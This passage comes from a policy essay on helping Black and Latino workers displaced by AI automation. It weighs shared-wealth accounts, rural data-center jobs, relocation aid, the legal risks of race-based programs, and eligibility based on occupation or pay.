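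Some proposals go further and would share out the wealth AI creates. Anthropic, for example, suggests a capital account for every American. Equal accounts would address the disparity behind McKinsey's $43 billion wealth estimate. If a tenth of the new wealth were split equally among all households, the annual shortfall would shrink by a tenth, to about $39 billion.

### Jobs where people live

Trained workers still need jobs nearby, and new data centers could be one source of them in the rural South. The Joint Center, a think tank focused on Black Americans, argues in *Opportunities and Challenges of AI for Black Workers in the Rural South* (2026) that discussions of AI and rural America largely ignore Black workers, although both they and new data centers are concentrated in the South. It finds that Black workers are overrepresented in 17 of the 30 occupations most vulnerable to automation.

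The Joint Center wants opportunities to retrain, along with agreements between towns and companies that reflect residents' economic, cultural and environmental priorities. A county could, for instance, ask a data center developer to hire local apprentices or pay for a course at the nearest community college. The county has the most leverage before it grants permits and tax breaks.

The evidence for this approach is limited. The Joint Center interviewed workforce and education professionals, mainly in Alabama. Interviews can reveal obstacles, but they can't measure whether an agreement raises employment. As with semiconductor plants, most of the jobs at a data center are in building it. An electrician who learned the trade on the site could find other work afterward, while a laborer hired for 18 months might be unemployed again.

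An alternative is to help people move to where the jobs are. Hyman found that retraining under Trade Adjustment Assistance made workers in the hardest-hit regions more likely to change industry and move to places with better opportunities. Help with moving costs might let more people move.

### Should help depend on race?

Programs reserved for Black or Latino workers are hard to defend in court. Courts allow the government to treat people differently by race only in narrow circumstances, and federal employment law generally bars employers from choosing trainees by race. In 2021 Congress approved about $4 billion to pay off the debts of minority farmers. White farmers sued, judges halted the payments, and Congress repealed the program in 2022.

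A program only for Black and Latino workers would also arguably be unfair. McKinsey projects the same fall in demand for Black and White mail sorters. The program would exclude about 7.1 million of the 11 million people who may need a new occupation, and many of those excluded are just as poor as the workers it would help.

Targeting by occupation or pay would reach most of the same Black and Latino workers. The table uses McKinsey's base case and assumes, as before, that 80% of the Black and Latino workers in this position, and 70% of the others, earn less than $38,000.

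| Who qualifies | Black and Latino workers reached | Other workers reached |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Latino workers only | 3.9 million | 0 |
| Anyone who has to leave a shrinking occupation | 3.9 million | 7.1 million |
| Those of them who earn less than $38,000 | 3.1 million | 5.0 million |

A pay limit would save money but exclude most postal workers, so a rule based on occupation fits this problem better. Such a rule is also consistent with Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, which favors targeted help that adapts to uneven effects over sweeping intervention. But officials would have to identify shrinking occupations in time, and McKinsey's changing forecasts for transportation show how hard that is.

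Equal help would leave the ratio between the groups unchanged. If a program found good new jobs for half of the workers who needed them, whatever their race, the number still without a new job would fall from 79 to about 40 per 1,000 Black and Latino workers, and from 66 to 33 per 1,000 White workers. The difference would halve, but Black and Latino workers would still be 20% more likely to need help.

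A program could also reduce the ratio through its choice of occupations. Black workers are 1.7 times as likely as White workers to work in transportation and material moving, but only 1.2 times as likely to work in office support. Starting with warehouses, delivery firms and the Postal Service would reach a larger share of the Black workers at risk than starting with offices.

The main argument for considering race is that workers leaving the same occupation may have unequal chances afterward, which targeting help by occupation cannot correct. A Black packer with a new certificate, for example, may still have less saved than a White colleague and hear back from fewer employers.

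Enforcing existing anti-discrimination law could help without requiring a program limited by race. In their résumé experiment with large companies, Kline, Rose and Walters found that about a fifth of the firms accounted for nearly half of the callbacks Black applicants lost. Investigators could therefore do a lot by focusing on relatively few employers.
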